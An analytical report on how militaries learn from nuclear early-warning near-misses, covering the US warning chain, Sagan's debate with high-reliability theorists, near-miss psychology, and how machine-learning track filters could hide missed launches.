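# Barriers to organizational learning from nuclear safety near-misses

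## Nuclear warning, near-misses and the steps of learning

States with nuclear weapons run systems that watch for an attack and warn the people who could order a reply. These systems have given false warnings since their first years. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated that large numbers of missiles were coming over the horizon. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, which made an attack hard to believe, and officers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) doubted the warning. The radar had picked up echoes of its own beam from the rising moon. Engineers then changed the system to reject lunar echoes.

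The Thule report was a false alarm, a warning of attack when there is none. It was also a near-miss, an event that could have led to serious harm but did not, whether through safeguards, judgment or luck. Near-misses also include accidents, such as a bomb falling from an aircraft without exploding. Anomalies are a wider category still, covering any system output or behaviour that departs from what people expected, harmful or not. Most anomalies have no further consequences. An organization that wants to learn from its near-misses has to pick them out of many anomalies, without a disaster to draw attention to them.

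Most of the public evidence on how military organizations learn from nuclear near-misses is American, which limits what it can show about other countries. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, point out how much the nuclear states differ. The United States and Russia run vast systems from the Cold War. China has a simpler one and can add new technology quickly, while India and Pakistan keep command close to their political centres. American practice may therefore be a fair guide to what Russia does but a poor one for Pakistan.

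### How a warning travels

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the systems, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. By some estimates, the American version has more than 200 separate systems, most of which also serve conventional forces. The warning chain is the part of NC3 that passes a report of attack from sensors through computers, analysts and commanders to national leaders.

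The American warning chain starts with satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, usually within about a minute of launch. Albon (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, that the Space Force, which runs these satellites, had retired the last two of its Defense Support Program satellites as it prepares a new generation. Software on the ground turns the infrared data into tracks, and a crew judges which tracks are missiles. Ayre (2026), in *Seconds Matter*, describes the operations floor at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where timelines shrink from minutes to seconds once the first alert arrives.

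Ground radars provide a second check, but they can track a missile only after it climbs above their horizon, which may take ten minutes or more for a missile launched from deep inside Russia. A computer system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the sensor data and characterizes the threat. When the data cross preset thresholds, the software automatically raises an alert. In the United States, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, it does so only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The alert then goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers check it against other sources.

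The warning then passes through a series of conferences, in effect telephone calls with more senior people at each stage. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who looked into false alerts for the Senate in 1980, described three levels. In a missile display conference, the duty officers of the main command centres evaluated a reading. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior commanders, who could start to ready their forces. A missile attack conference brought in the president. Present procedures are secret and the names may have changed, but a warning still has to get from a duty crew to the head of state.

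There is very little time for this. A land-based missile needs about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may need 15 or fewer. No official timetable is public, and the usual figures are estimates by former officers and scholars, notably Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. By these estimates, the warning crew has about three minutes from the first sensor data to reach a preliminary judgment. The conferences take several more, and a launch order needs some minutes to reach the crews and take effect. That leaves a president perhaps six to twelve minutes to decide if the missile is land-based, and almost none if it comes from a submarine near the coast. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope.

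By these figures, waiting for radar can use up a third of a long-range missile's flight, which makes the two-sensor rule hard to follow. The rule also protects only against faults in the sensors, but the false alerts at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 began in the computers and communications equipment that handled warning data.

### Five steps of learning

An organization learns from a near-miss by noticing it, reporting it, sharing the report, investigating the cause and correcting it, and each step can fail in a different way.

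1. Noticing fails when staff see a harmless ending and conclude that the system worked.
2. Reporting fails when the people involved keep the event out of the record, or describe it as minor, to protect themselves or their unit.
3. Sharing fails when compartmentalization, the practice of restricting secret information to people who need it for their own task, keeps the report from others who run the same equipment.
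4. Investigating fails through operator blame, when an inquiry ends with the error of the person nearest the event and never reaches the root cause: the design, procedural or organizational condition without which the event would not have happened and which would allow it to recur.
5. Correcting fails when an organization knows the fault but lets parochial interests, meaning the budget, mission, career and reputation interests of a unit or service, outweigh the repair.

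The order matters because an event must be reported before anyone can investigate it. The Thule alarm was an easy case at the first step because it was loud, reached senior officers at once, and had a physical cause that engineers could name. Catching less obvious faults depends on somebody paying attention. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a military publicity profile, gives a small example. Sharks, a junior operator in a mobile missile-warning unit, spotted and reported a major system fault, which led to an urgent fix. She also wrote an interim procedure so that crews could work safely. The profile omits what the fault was, and it can't show how often operators report such faults, because publicity offices do not write up those who keep quiet.

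### What is automated already

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes current early-warning systems as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. Most of this software follows fixed rules. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that planners of nuclear systems have preferred such software because its reasoning is predictable and people can verify it. Rules can be wrong, as at Thule, but an engineer can read them and find the mistake. Machine-learning software derives its own criteria from examples, often in a form that no engineer can read, which makes the investigating step harder.

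Two newer tools are in service. NORAD's Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Operators previously could not see the whole picture because the data stayed in separate systems. FORGE is new ground software for the missile-warning satellites. Space Operations Command, then the Space Force's operational arm, announced that a squadron at Buckley had accepted the second FORGE delivery on 23 September 2025, adding the software that processes the warning data.

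It is unclear whether FORGE contains machine learning. The official announcement promises more speed, accuracy and automation but does not mention AI. SciTec (2025), the contractor that wrote the processing software, advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and credited the new processing with a large gain in sensitivity. Companies have an incentive to make such claims in press releases, but this one is specific enough to assume that some machine learning already runs in a fielded American warning system. There is no public information about which functions it performs. SciTec also says it can now deliver improvements continuously to the operational system, which could speed up repairs but also introduce new faults.

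### What is in development

The best documented project is a filter for false tracks, which are objects that a warning system mistakenly follows as missiles. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply only about five real events a month, which looks too low given the missile war in Ukraine at the time, so they probably measure different things. The project, called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, won an internal competition and had a budget of $5.4 million. Its algorithms analyse dozens of features of a track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and sort events into real and false as they happen.

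In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the filter could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real events. This result is stronger the more real events the sample contained. Sodders does not give that number, which is a large gap in the public evidence for a system meant never to miss an attack. When a test produces no misses in *n* real events, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). If the sample had the one-in-1,200 ratio of daily operations, it held about 83 real events, and the filter might miss up to 3.6% of launches. If half the tracks were real, the limit falls below 0.01%.

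Accounts also differ on what the operator would see. Sodders reports that the project aims to present fewer false events to operators. In Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024), John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which builds the software, described a system that marks doubtful tracks but still shows them to a person, who decides. The Space Force planned to accept the filter in early 2025, but there is no public confirmation that it did. In November 2026, Agahi still discussed it as something that might succeed.

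The Space Force also wants to use AI elsewhere in its ground processing. Colonel Robert Davis, then in charge of buying its warning satellites, described the plan in March 2025 at a panel in AFA's *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats* (2025). AI would first help the human operator in the processing chain, and later search the data that nobody now examines, which Davis guessed was 90% of each day's collection.

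### What is only proposed

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, was still asking companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software should merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports and give alerts with confidence scores. It should display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. The alerts may support a human analyst or feed "automated workflows". The request covers space and missile threats in general, so it is unclear whether the software would be used for nuclear warning.

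Other ideas are further off. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, published in March 2026, says mission-specific AI could include, for example, a tool that identifies the type of missile a warning crew is tracking. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner expect AI to fuse sensor data and tell warheads from decoys, but they infer this from official statements and open literature, since much of NC3 is secret. One proposal that Agahi collects would help with the noticing step by having software check sensor readings for patterns that point to a broken instrument. Technical failures have caused several past false alarms.

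### Which errors would come to light

Organizations can more easily learn from an AI component's false alarms than from its missed attacks. If the component takes something harmless for an attack, it raises an alarm that people discuss and remember, as they did over Thule. If it takes a real missile for a false track and removes it, the operator sees an ordinary screen and has nothing to report. Radars, allies or news reports may record the same launch, but the mistake comes out only if someone compares those records with what the filter removed. A filter that shows its doubtful tracks, as Stengel described, gives the operator a chance to object. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, reduces that chance. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov was able to judge a satellite alarm false, against the indications of his own computers, because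 the system had shown it to him.

The filter may also become less accurate over time as real data come to differ from its training data, a problem called model drift. Warning data are about to change a good deal. Stengel said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and that his company must add each new foreign weapon to the training material. The Space Force is also replacing its satellites. Periodic retesting against known launches would catch drift, which might otherwise go unnoticed until the filter missed a missile.

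### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly answered concerns about AI with promises about the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the agreement is nonbinding. He also describes a wider promise in a 2022 United Nations working paper, in which the United States, Britain and France undertook to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. US Strategic Command, which commands the American nuclear forces, told Congress much the same in 2025. A draft State Department declaration on military AI had similar language, but the published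 version omits nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are party to neither the Biden–Xi agreement nor the 2022 paper.

The Biden–Xi agreement does not cover the rest of the warning chain, so a president could keep full authority over the decision and still make it on false information. The 2022 wording addresses this problem by including the actions that inform a decision, but it does not define "critical" or "involvement". No government has published a list of which actions are "critical", and a filter that sorts thousands of tracks a month in peacetime might well not be on it. "Involvement" is vaguer. An operator who watches the screen is involved, but cannot judge a track that software removed before it got there.

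Shanahan's main worry is AI outside the formal nuclear system, in intelligence analysis, conventional weapons and ordinary office software. Errors there could pass into nuclear assessments without leaders knowing that AI was involved. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. In September 2025, he wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That is hard to reconcile with SciTec's claims about FORGE a month later, or with Strategic Command's testimony in March 2025, when it described opportunities to bring machine learning into the "nuclear systems architecture". Neither the Biden–Xi agreement nor the 2022 paper requires governments to record, report or investigate errors by AI components in the warning chain.

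## The dispute over whether hazardous organizations learn from near-misses

Scholars have disagreed since the 1980s about whether organizations that run hazardous technology carry out these five steps. High-reliability theorists hold that well-run organizations can operate it with very few accidents, partly by learning from errors. Normal accident theorists hold that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads quickly and leaves little time to intervene. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to test the two theories against each other.

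### Aircraft carriers as a model of learning

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984, five years after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Around the same time, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began working together at the University of California, Berkeley. As Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, they were first interested in catastrophes with organizational causes, such as the collapse of a hotel walkway in 1981. They then studied organizations that rarely failed: an electricity grid, air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Paul Schulman later did similar work at a nuclear power plant.

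High-reliability researchers' best-known evidence comes from aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes operations aboard two of them. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority, and the duty, to stop flight operations at once if he saw danger. His superiors might criticize the decision later, but did not penalize him for being wrong and often congratulated him in public if he was right. Crews also checked one another constantly. Before each landing, sailors set four engines by hand to match the weight of the aircraft, so that the cables on deck would stop it safely. As many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening as the settings were read out, ready to point out an error.

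Almost the whole crew changed every 40 months, so sailors had to pass lessons on. Senior enlisted sailors moved between similar ships and took their experience with them. Officers rotated too, and told "sea stories" about what had gone wrong elsewhere. The Navy's written procedures also recorded past errors, since they mostly prohibited actions that had ended badly.

Later researchers turned such observations into a general list of habits, which the computer scientist Dietterich (2018) summarizes in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. High-reliability organizations study their near-misses and encourage staff to report every mistake and anomaly. They circulate the reports widely, in the hope that someone with the right expertise will see them. They also treat a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.

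The carrier USS *Enterprise* made its 250,000th arrested landing in 1987, after about a million engine settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites Navy figures showing that 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. This drop is weak evidence for learning, because the Navy had far fewer aircraft by 2015 and had rebuilt its carriers with angled decks and better landing aids.

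According to a footnote in the 1987 article, setting errors that somebody corrected in time were "nonreportable", so nobody documented them. The article's estimate of the rate of serious errors therefore came from the memories of experienced crew, who thought there had been six or seven across the fleet in 20 years. Carrier crews were very good at noticing and correcting errors, but they left no record that could show whether close calls were becoming more common.

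It is also doubtful how much of this applies to nuclear warning. A carrier crew might set the engines up to a thousand times on a busy day and see each result within seconds, but no warning crew has ever seen a real nuclear attack on its country. Stopping work on a flight deck in peacetime is also safe, or at least safer than carrying on, whereas a warning crew that stops to sort out a fault leaves the country without warning of an attack.

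### Sagan's reasons for expecting poor learning

Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition) that complexity and tight coupling make a major accident more likely over time, whatever people do to improve safety. On this view, even excellent learning is not enough, because the next accident will come from a combination of failures that nobody has seen before. Repairing the causes of the last accident therefore gives limited protection, and repairs can add parts that create new combinations of failures.

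Sagan accepted much of this but added that organizations learn badly from the failures they do see. His *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives four reasons.

The causes of near-misses are often ambiguous. When officers dismiss a false alarm in time, the equipment has failed but the checks have worked. Sagan expected people to interpret such events in line with what they already believed, and then to remember them that way. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, makes the same point by citing James March and Johan Olsen, who wrote that organizations develop "myths, fictions, legends, folklore, and illusions".

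Inquiries are also political because their findings affect careers and budgets. The officers who oversee an inquiry may have approved the procedure that failed, which would give them an incentive to find that a junior person did not follow it.

Near-miss reports are unreliable because often only the people closest to an incident know about it. An operator who reports his own mistake risks punishment, but may face no consequences if he keeps quiet. His commanders then see fewer incidents than actually happen and become overconfident.

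Secrecy keeps the lessons of a near-miss from other units that could use them. It also keeps out independent critics, who might challenge an organization's account of its own mistakes.

Sagan later argued in *Limits of safety* (1995), the abstract of a conference talk, that parochial interests are the reason why learning from accidents and near-accidents is constrained. He added that new nuclear states are likely to run even greater risks. This prediction from American evidence depends on whether a small arsenal under close political control has the same problems as a large one.

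Aircraft carriers are a partial counterexample to Sagan's argument about reporting, since the Navy removed the penalty for raising an alarm. But a dozen people would see a wrong setting on a carrier, so a sailor gained little by hiding it. A two-person missile crew in an underground control centre has far fewer witnesses and may have more to gain by hiding a mistake.

### How Sagan tested the two theories

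A few decades without an accidental nuclear war are compatible with either theory, because Perrow expected serious accidents to be rare as well as inevitable. If the chance of accidental nuclear war were 1% a year, for example, there would still be a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one. Sagan therefore looked at near-misses to see which theory better described how they arose and what the military did afterwards.

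He set out each theory's predictions in a table that Borrie reproduces. On learning, high-reliability theorists expect trial and error to work, supplemented by simulation and foresight. Normal accident theorists expect people to deny responsibility, file faulty reports and reconstruct history in their own favour. Nuclear weapons looked like a favourable case for high-reliability theory because the safety record appeared excellent, the armed forces had plenty of money and discipline, and everybody involved knew how serious an accident could be.

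Sagan's evidence came from interviews with officers and from formerly classified military documents, including command histories, many of which he obtained through the Freedom of Information Act. Robertson's review of *The Limits of Safety* explains that Sagan tested the theories on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, NORAD's warning system, and the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule in 1968. He then used later events, such as the nuclear alert of October 1973, to check whether the military had learned from earlier ones. This comparison of behaviour before and after a near-miss is the most useful part of his method for studying learning. Most of his other evidence shows that near-misses happened, which both theories allow.

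Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted normal accident theory better. He blamed the limits of organizations in general rather than unusual carelessness in the military. In a passage from the book's conclusion that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that the forces performed less well than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He also thought the burden of proof should fall on people who say states can manage nuclear weapons safely forever.

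His method has a weakness that favours his conclusion. He searched the archives for close calls, so he was likely to find them, but nobody has counted the faults that crews noticed and fixed without any fuss. The documents also partly support the opposing view, because somebody reported each incident that appears in a command history, so at least the reporting step worked.

### The 1994 exchange

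The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a symposium on Sagan's book in December 1994. In "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that Sagan had assembled "high-reliability theory" himself from scattered studies and had made it much more optimistic than the researchers he attributed it to. He said the Berkeley group had asked how certain organizations performed so well, and had never claimed that good design and management were enough to prevent accidents, or that other organizations could achieve the same results by copying a list of features.

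In a rejoinder to Perrow, La Porte and Rochlin argued that the two approaches were complementary, since one explained why some systems were prone to accidents and the other studied what people did to avoid them. They also argued that normal accident theory is hard to refute, because its defenders can always respond to a long run of safe operation by saying that the accident has not happened yet.

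Perrow welcomed Sagan's book as an improvement on his own theory, which had dealt mainly with the structure of systems and paid less attention to the interests of the people running them. He wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". In his reply, "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", Sagan argued that research should concentrate on conflicts of interest within and around organizations.

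La Porte's objection is a fair point about what the Berkeley group claimed, but it also makes the group's high-reliability research less reassuring. If the group never claimed that its findings would hold elsewhere, nobody can cite the carriers as evidence that nuclear forces learn well. Roberts has since cautioned that the group studied subunits of larger organizations, which were not necessarily representative. According to Bourrier (2011), the researchers decided at the outset which organizations counted as highly reliable. She also criticizes the opposing theory, normal accident theory, noting that it applies to very few accidents.

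Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that positions in the dispute have been remarkably stable and that the main issues remain unresolved. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the high-reliability findings are much use for complex, high-risk systems. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, suggests that a formal system for learning from incidents could bridge the two theories.

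Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers have tried to measure the effect of high-reliability practices, and the results are mixed. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, a review of eight studies, includes one in which hospitals that adopted the practices cut serious safety events by 32%. But in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) surveyed 25 children's hospital organizations and found no significant link between their overall high-reliability score and patient harm. Better safety culture was associated with less harm, but this result is weak because it was one of several comparisons on a small sample and only just reached statistical significance. Nuclear forces have too few injuries for researchers to measure the effect in the same way.

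### Learning from events that almost happened

Both theories have to deal with the rarity of these events. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) ask how an organization can learn when it has had only one case, or none. They describe how it can experience its few events more richly, by examining more aspects of each one and collecting several interpretations of it. It can also simulate experience, by working through near-misses and imagined events as though they had gone further.

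Commercial aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) observes that airlines have too few accidents to rely on them for lessons. It recommends treating a unique event as a detailed story instead of a single data point.

March and colleagues also explain why near-misses are hard to interpret. When two aircraft almost collide, the same facts can support the conclusion that the danger is real, because the aircraft came so close, or that the system is safe, because the pilots avoided each other. More detail may not settle the question, since the dispute is about what would have happened if something else had gone wrong.

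They distinguish between an interpretation that an organization's members agree on, which lets them act together, and one that is correct. An organization needs both, and Sagan's critics and supporters could both use the distinction. A military command is well placed to get agreement because it can write the lesson into a regulation and train everybody to follow it, but if the lesson is wrong, the same discipline will spread the mistake.

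### Observations that would favour each side

The two positions lead to different expectations at each of the learning steps.

| Step | Would favour the high-reliability view | Would favour Sagan |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Crews look for the cause of an anomaly even when it did no harm | Crews take a harmless ending as proof that the safeguards work |
| Reporting | Units report their own errors, including those that nobody else saw | Interviews or private papers bring out incidents that official reports omit |
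| Sharing | Other units change their practice after one unit's near-miss | A second unit repeats an error that the first had already reported |
| Investigating | Inquiries find fault with designs and senior decisions | Inquiries end in operator blame |
| Correcting | Repairs come promptly and the root cause does not recur | A known fault stays in place because the repair would cost money or interfere with a mission |

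Recurrence is probably the best single test of whether an organization has learned, but the result depends on how broadly one defines the root cause. Borrie attributes NORAD's false alerts of November 1979 and June 1980 to an exercise tape and a faulty computer chip, respectively. Under a narrow definition, these were separate problems that engineers could fix in turn, but under a broad one the same problem recurred, because false data reached the warning displays twice in seven months.

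The same test would apply to an AI component and the people who would have to learn from its errors. Dietterich argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability. His example is face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events. It helped them catch 234 wanted people and produced 2,451 false alarms. A careful police force could manage this by having someone check every alarm, but an officer facing an armed suspect could not. A missile-warning filter would operate under both conditions. In peacetime it would sort thousands of tracks a month, and analysts would have time to check its decisions. It might also have to sort a real attack in a few minutes, so any learning would have to take place in peacetime.

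Dietterich wants AI systems to monitor their own behaviour for anomalies and near-misses, and to combine diverse models so that they do not all share one critical error. This could help detect near-misses, since a second model might flag a track that the first had removed. But Sagan warned in 1995 that redundant safety devices often have hidden faults in common. Two filters trained on the same recorded launches could easily miss the same unfamiliar missile, and their agreement would make the mistake harder to notice.

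## Noticing: how near-misses come to look like successes

Sagan expected people to interpret an ambiguous incident to fit what they already believed. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study risk at Georgetown University, suspected a simpler fault, that people judge a decision by its outcome even when they have no career to protect or secret to keep. If they are right, many near-misses go unreported because nobody thinks there is anything to report.

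### The lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, failure, or a near-miss, where chance averted the failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager similarly to the successful one, and both significantly better than the one who failed. Students and NASA personnel both showed this pattern. The experiment could have missed a small penalty for the near-miss, but any such penalty was much smaller than the penalty for failing.

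Further experiments examined how information about near-misses affects people's decisions. One group read data on past failures and a paragraph about near-misses, while a comparison group read only the data. In a computer simulation, students planned a Mars rover's daily operations, could look up estimates of damage to its wheels, and received payoffs for their results. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

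Surviving a hazard can be real evidence that the hazard is small, so some of the added confidence after a near-miss may be reasonable. Suppose a rover driver thinks a storm wrecks the vehicle either 40% or 10% of the time, and considers both equally likely. After three safe passages, the lower figure is more than three times as likely as the higher one, and the overall risk falls from 25% to about 17%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. In nuclear warning nobody knows the true probability, so an officer can reasonably feel somewhat reassured by a harmless alarm, as long as he doesn't feel safer than the evidence justifies.

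How people interpret a near-miss also affects how they respond to the next danger. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw an earlier near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

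These experiments apply to only some nuclear near-misses. Tinsley and colleagues define near-misses as "chance-dependent good outcomes" and exclude last-minute heroic efforts to avert a crisis. Their results are therefore more relevant to a false alarm that ended harmlessly by coincidence than to Petrov's decision in 1983. The participants also judged invented cases, with far less at stake than a warning crew would have.

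*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, a study led by Dillon, used NASA's reports of anomalies on unmanned missions. The reports cover 1989 to 2010, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). Staff reported more near-misses when the organization stressed safety and when a project had higher stakes. The reports alone cannot show whether staff noticed more near-misses or were just more willing to record them. In follow-up experiments, an emphasis on safety helped people tell a near-miss from a success, which suggests that noticing did improve.

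People also differ in whether they tend to find near-misses reassuring or alarming. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures this tendency. Scores predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario, so the same false alarm might worry one duty officer and reassure another.

### Luck or safeguards

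Scholars disagree about whether nuclear near-misses were successes. In *"On The Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed 37 crises and technical incidents since 1945 and argued that none came close to nuclear use. He credits human prudence and the precautions around the weapons, and sees no need to invoke luck. Lewis, Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House report, and concluded that the world has been lucky and that individuals averted disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author of the report, later argued that leaving luck out of the history makes people overconfident that leaders can control a nuclear crisis.

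One of the 13 cases dates from November 1962. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, was to warn of an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. According to Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016), the calls reached Gervase Cowell, who ran British intelligence in Moscow, after Soviet authorities had arrested Penkovsky. Cowell decided on his own judgment not to inform London.

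Tertrais could fairly call this prudence, since Cowell held a post that required judgment and he used it well, while Lewis and colleagues could fairly call it luck, since another officer might have passed the warning on. Much of the dispute is about how to classify such decisions. A sensible test is what most officers in the same post would have done. If nearly all of them would have stayed calm, the selection of officers worked as a safeguard. Otherwise, the outcome depended on who was on duty, which is luck. A military command could find out by giving many crews the same false warning in exercises, but no such results are public.

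Neither the number of harmless endings nor the number of years without an accidental nuclear war is enough to establish how high the risk was. If each of Tertrais's 37 episodes had carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, all of them would still have had a 47% chance of ending harmlessly. At 8% each, that chance would fall to about 5%.

The same problem affects official safety targets. Lewis and colleagues cite a standard that the American military's weapons agency proposed in 1957, under which a hydrogen bomb should have less than a one in 10 million chance of exploding by accident during its ten-year life. If 10,000 such bombs completed their service without an accidental explosion, that record would rule out, at 95% confidence, only risks above about one in 3,300, which is 3,000 times the limit. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* similarly notes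 that if engineers count only successes and failures, a rocket programme with many near-misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one that failed once.

Those who credit luck for the avoidance of nuclear war also have limited evidence. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, lists 13 well-documented close calls of accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. He treats the known cases as a lower bound, since many low-level alerts are presumably still secret and some operators probably never learned that they had nearly caused a disaster. But the number of close calls doesn't show how likely any of them was to end in war. The people involved usually have reasons to play such events down, though Bennett notes that they occasionally exaggerate them.

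Historians can learn more by examining each case and asking how many barriers were left when the event stopped. A warning that several officers independently rejected, with time to spare, supports Tertrais's argument. When one person averted harm by departing from procedure, the outcome is not evidence that the procedure works. Lewis and colleagues have the better argument in those cases. Confidence at the time is a poor guide to the risk. Bennett points out that later studies of the Cuban missile crisis and of Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, found much higher risks than top leaders had understood.

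### When alarms become routine

Most false warnings are much less dramatic than these cases. Hart and Goldwater reported that the United States held 3,703 routine missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats. Only a few warnings led to a threat assessment conference, among them the false alerts of November 1979 and June 1980. NORAD has published yearly figures for missile display conferences over a longer period.

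| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences to evaluate possible threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 |
| 1984 | 2,988 | 153 |

Over these eight years the officers held about seven routine conferences a day and almost three a week on possible threats. The number of threat conferences rose sixfold between 1977 and 1983. More foreign launches, new sensors or a stricter rule for calling a conference could also have caused this rise, so it does not prove that the system was getting worse. A high-reliability theorist could even read the figures as a good sign, because crews were examining thousands of readings that turned out to be harmless.

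The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a reason to worry about such routines in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. She described the normalization of deviance, in which a group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the standard. Engineers at NASA and its contractor found seal damage that the design did not allow for, investigated it, decided that enough margin remained, and formally accepted the risk. The next shuttle came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgment. They then compared new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, though on Vaughan's account they were following the rules throughout.

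NASA did something similar again before it lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. BYU News reports that foam had broken off and struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches, all of which ended well. Airlines can do the same. Georgetown McDonough reports that Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley observe in a study of airlines that success tends to make decision makers complacent, because they settle into routines and search less for improvements. According to Newswise, Madsen advised airline staff to look at events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now accepts as normal because they happen so often.

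A warning crew that dismisses a false alarm is doing its job, so the dismissal alone is not deviance. Normalization of deviance would set in if a sensor gave the same false reading every week and everyone learned to ignore it without asking for a repair. The habit would be hard to challenge because the crew would be right each time. There is little public evidence on how often this happened at NORAD. Officers began to ready forces in response to both the 1979 and 1980 alerts, which suggests they still took alarms seriously.

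### How an AI error can stay out of sight

Some AI errors would leave no trace, unlike an alarm that people have learned to ignore. In an issue of its risk magazine on close calls, LSE (2010) observes that emerging problems may be invisible because the critical data do not exist or have been collected in the wrong place. For example, undertakers may notice an unusual pattern of deaths before government departments do.

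A filter built to delete false tracks could create this problem. Sodders's rough figures imply about five real events a month. If the filter wrongly removed one real event in a hundred, it would lose a launch about once every 20 months, while discarding more than 5,000 false tracks each month. An officer who randomly checked 100 of the tracks deleted in the month of a lost launch would have only about a 2% chance of finding it. Checking the filter against launches known from other sources would be far more efficient. Until somebody does so, the visible results are all good: clearer screens, less work for crews, and fewer false tracks. The filter's managers would then be like the lucky manager in the experiment.

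A wrong output can also look like a right one. Older equipment often produces something odd when it fails. In June 1980, officers grew suspicious partly because the numbers of missiles on their displays kept changing. A machine-learning classifier gives a label and a confidence score whether or not it is correct. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how false data designed to deceive a neural network can make it misidentify its input with high confidence. The score helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the alerts scored at 90% turn out to be real. Engineers can check that against test launches, but not against a nuclear attack, because there are no examples.

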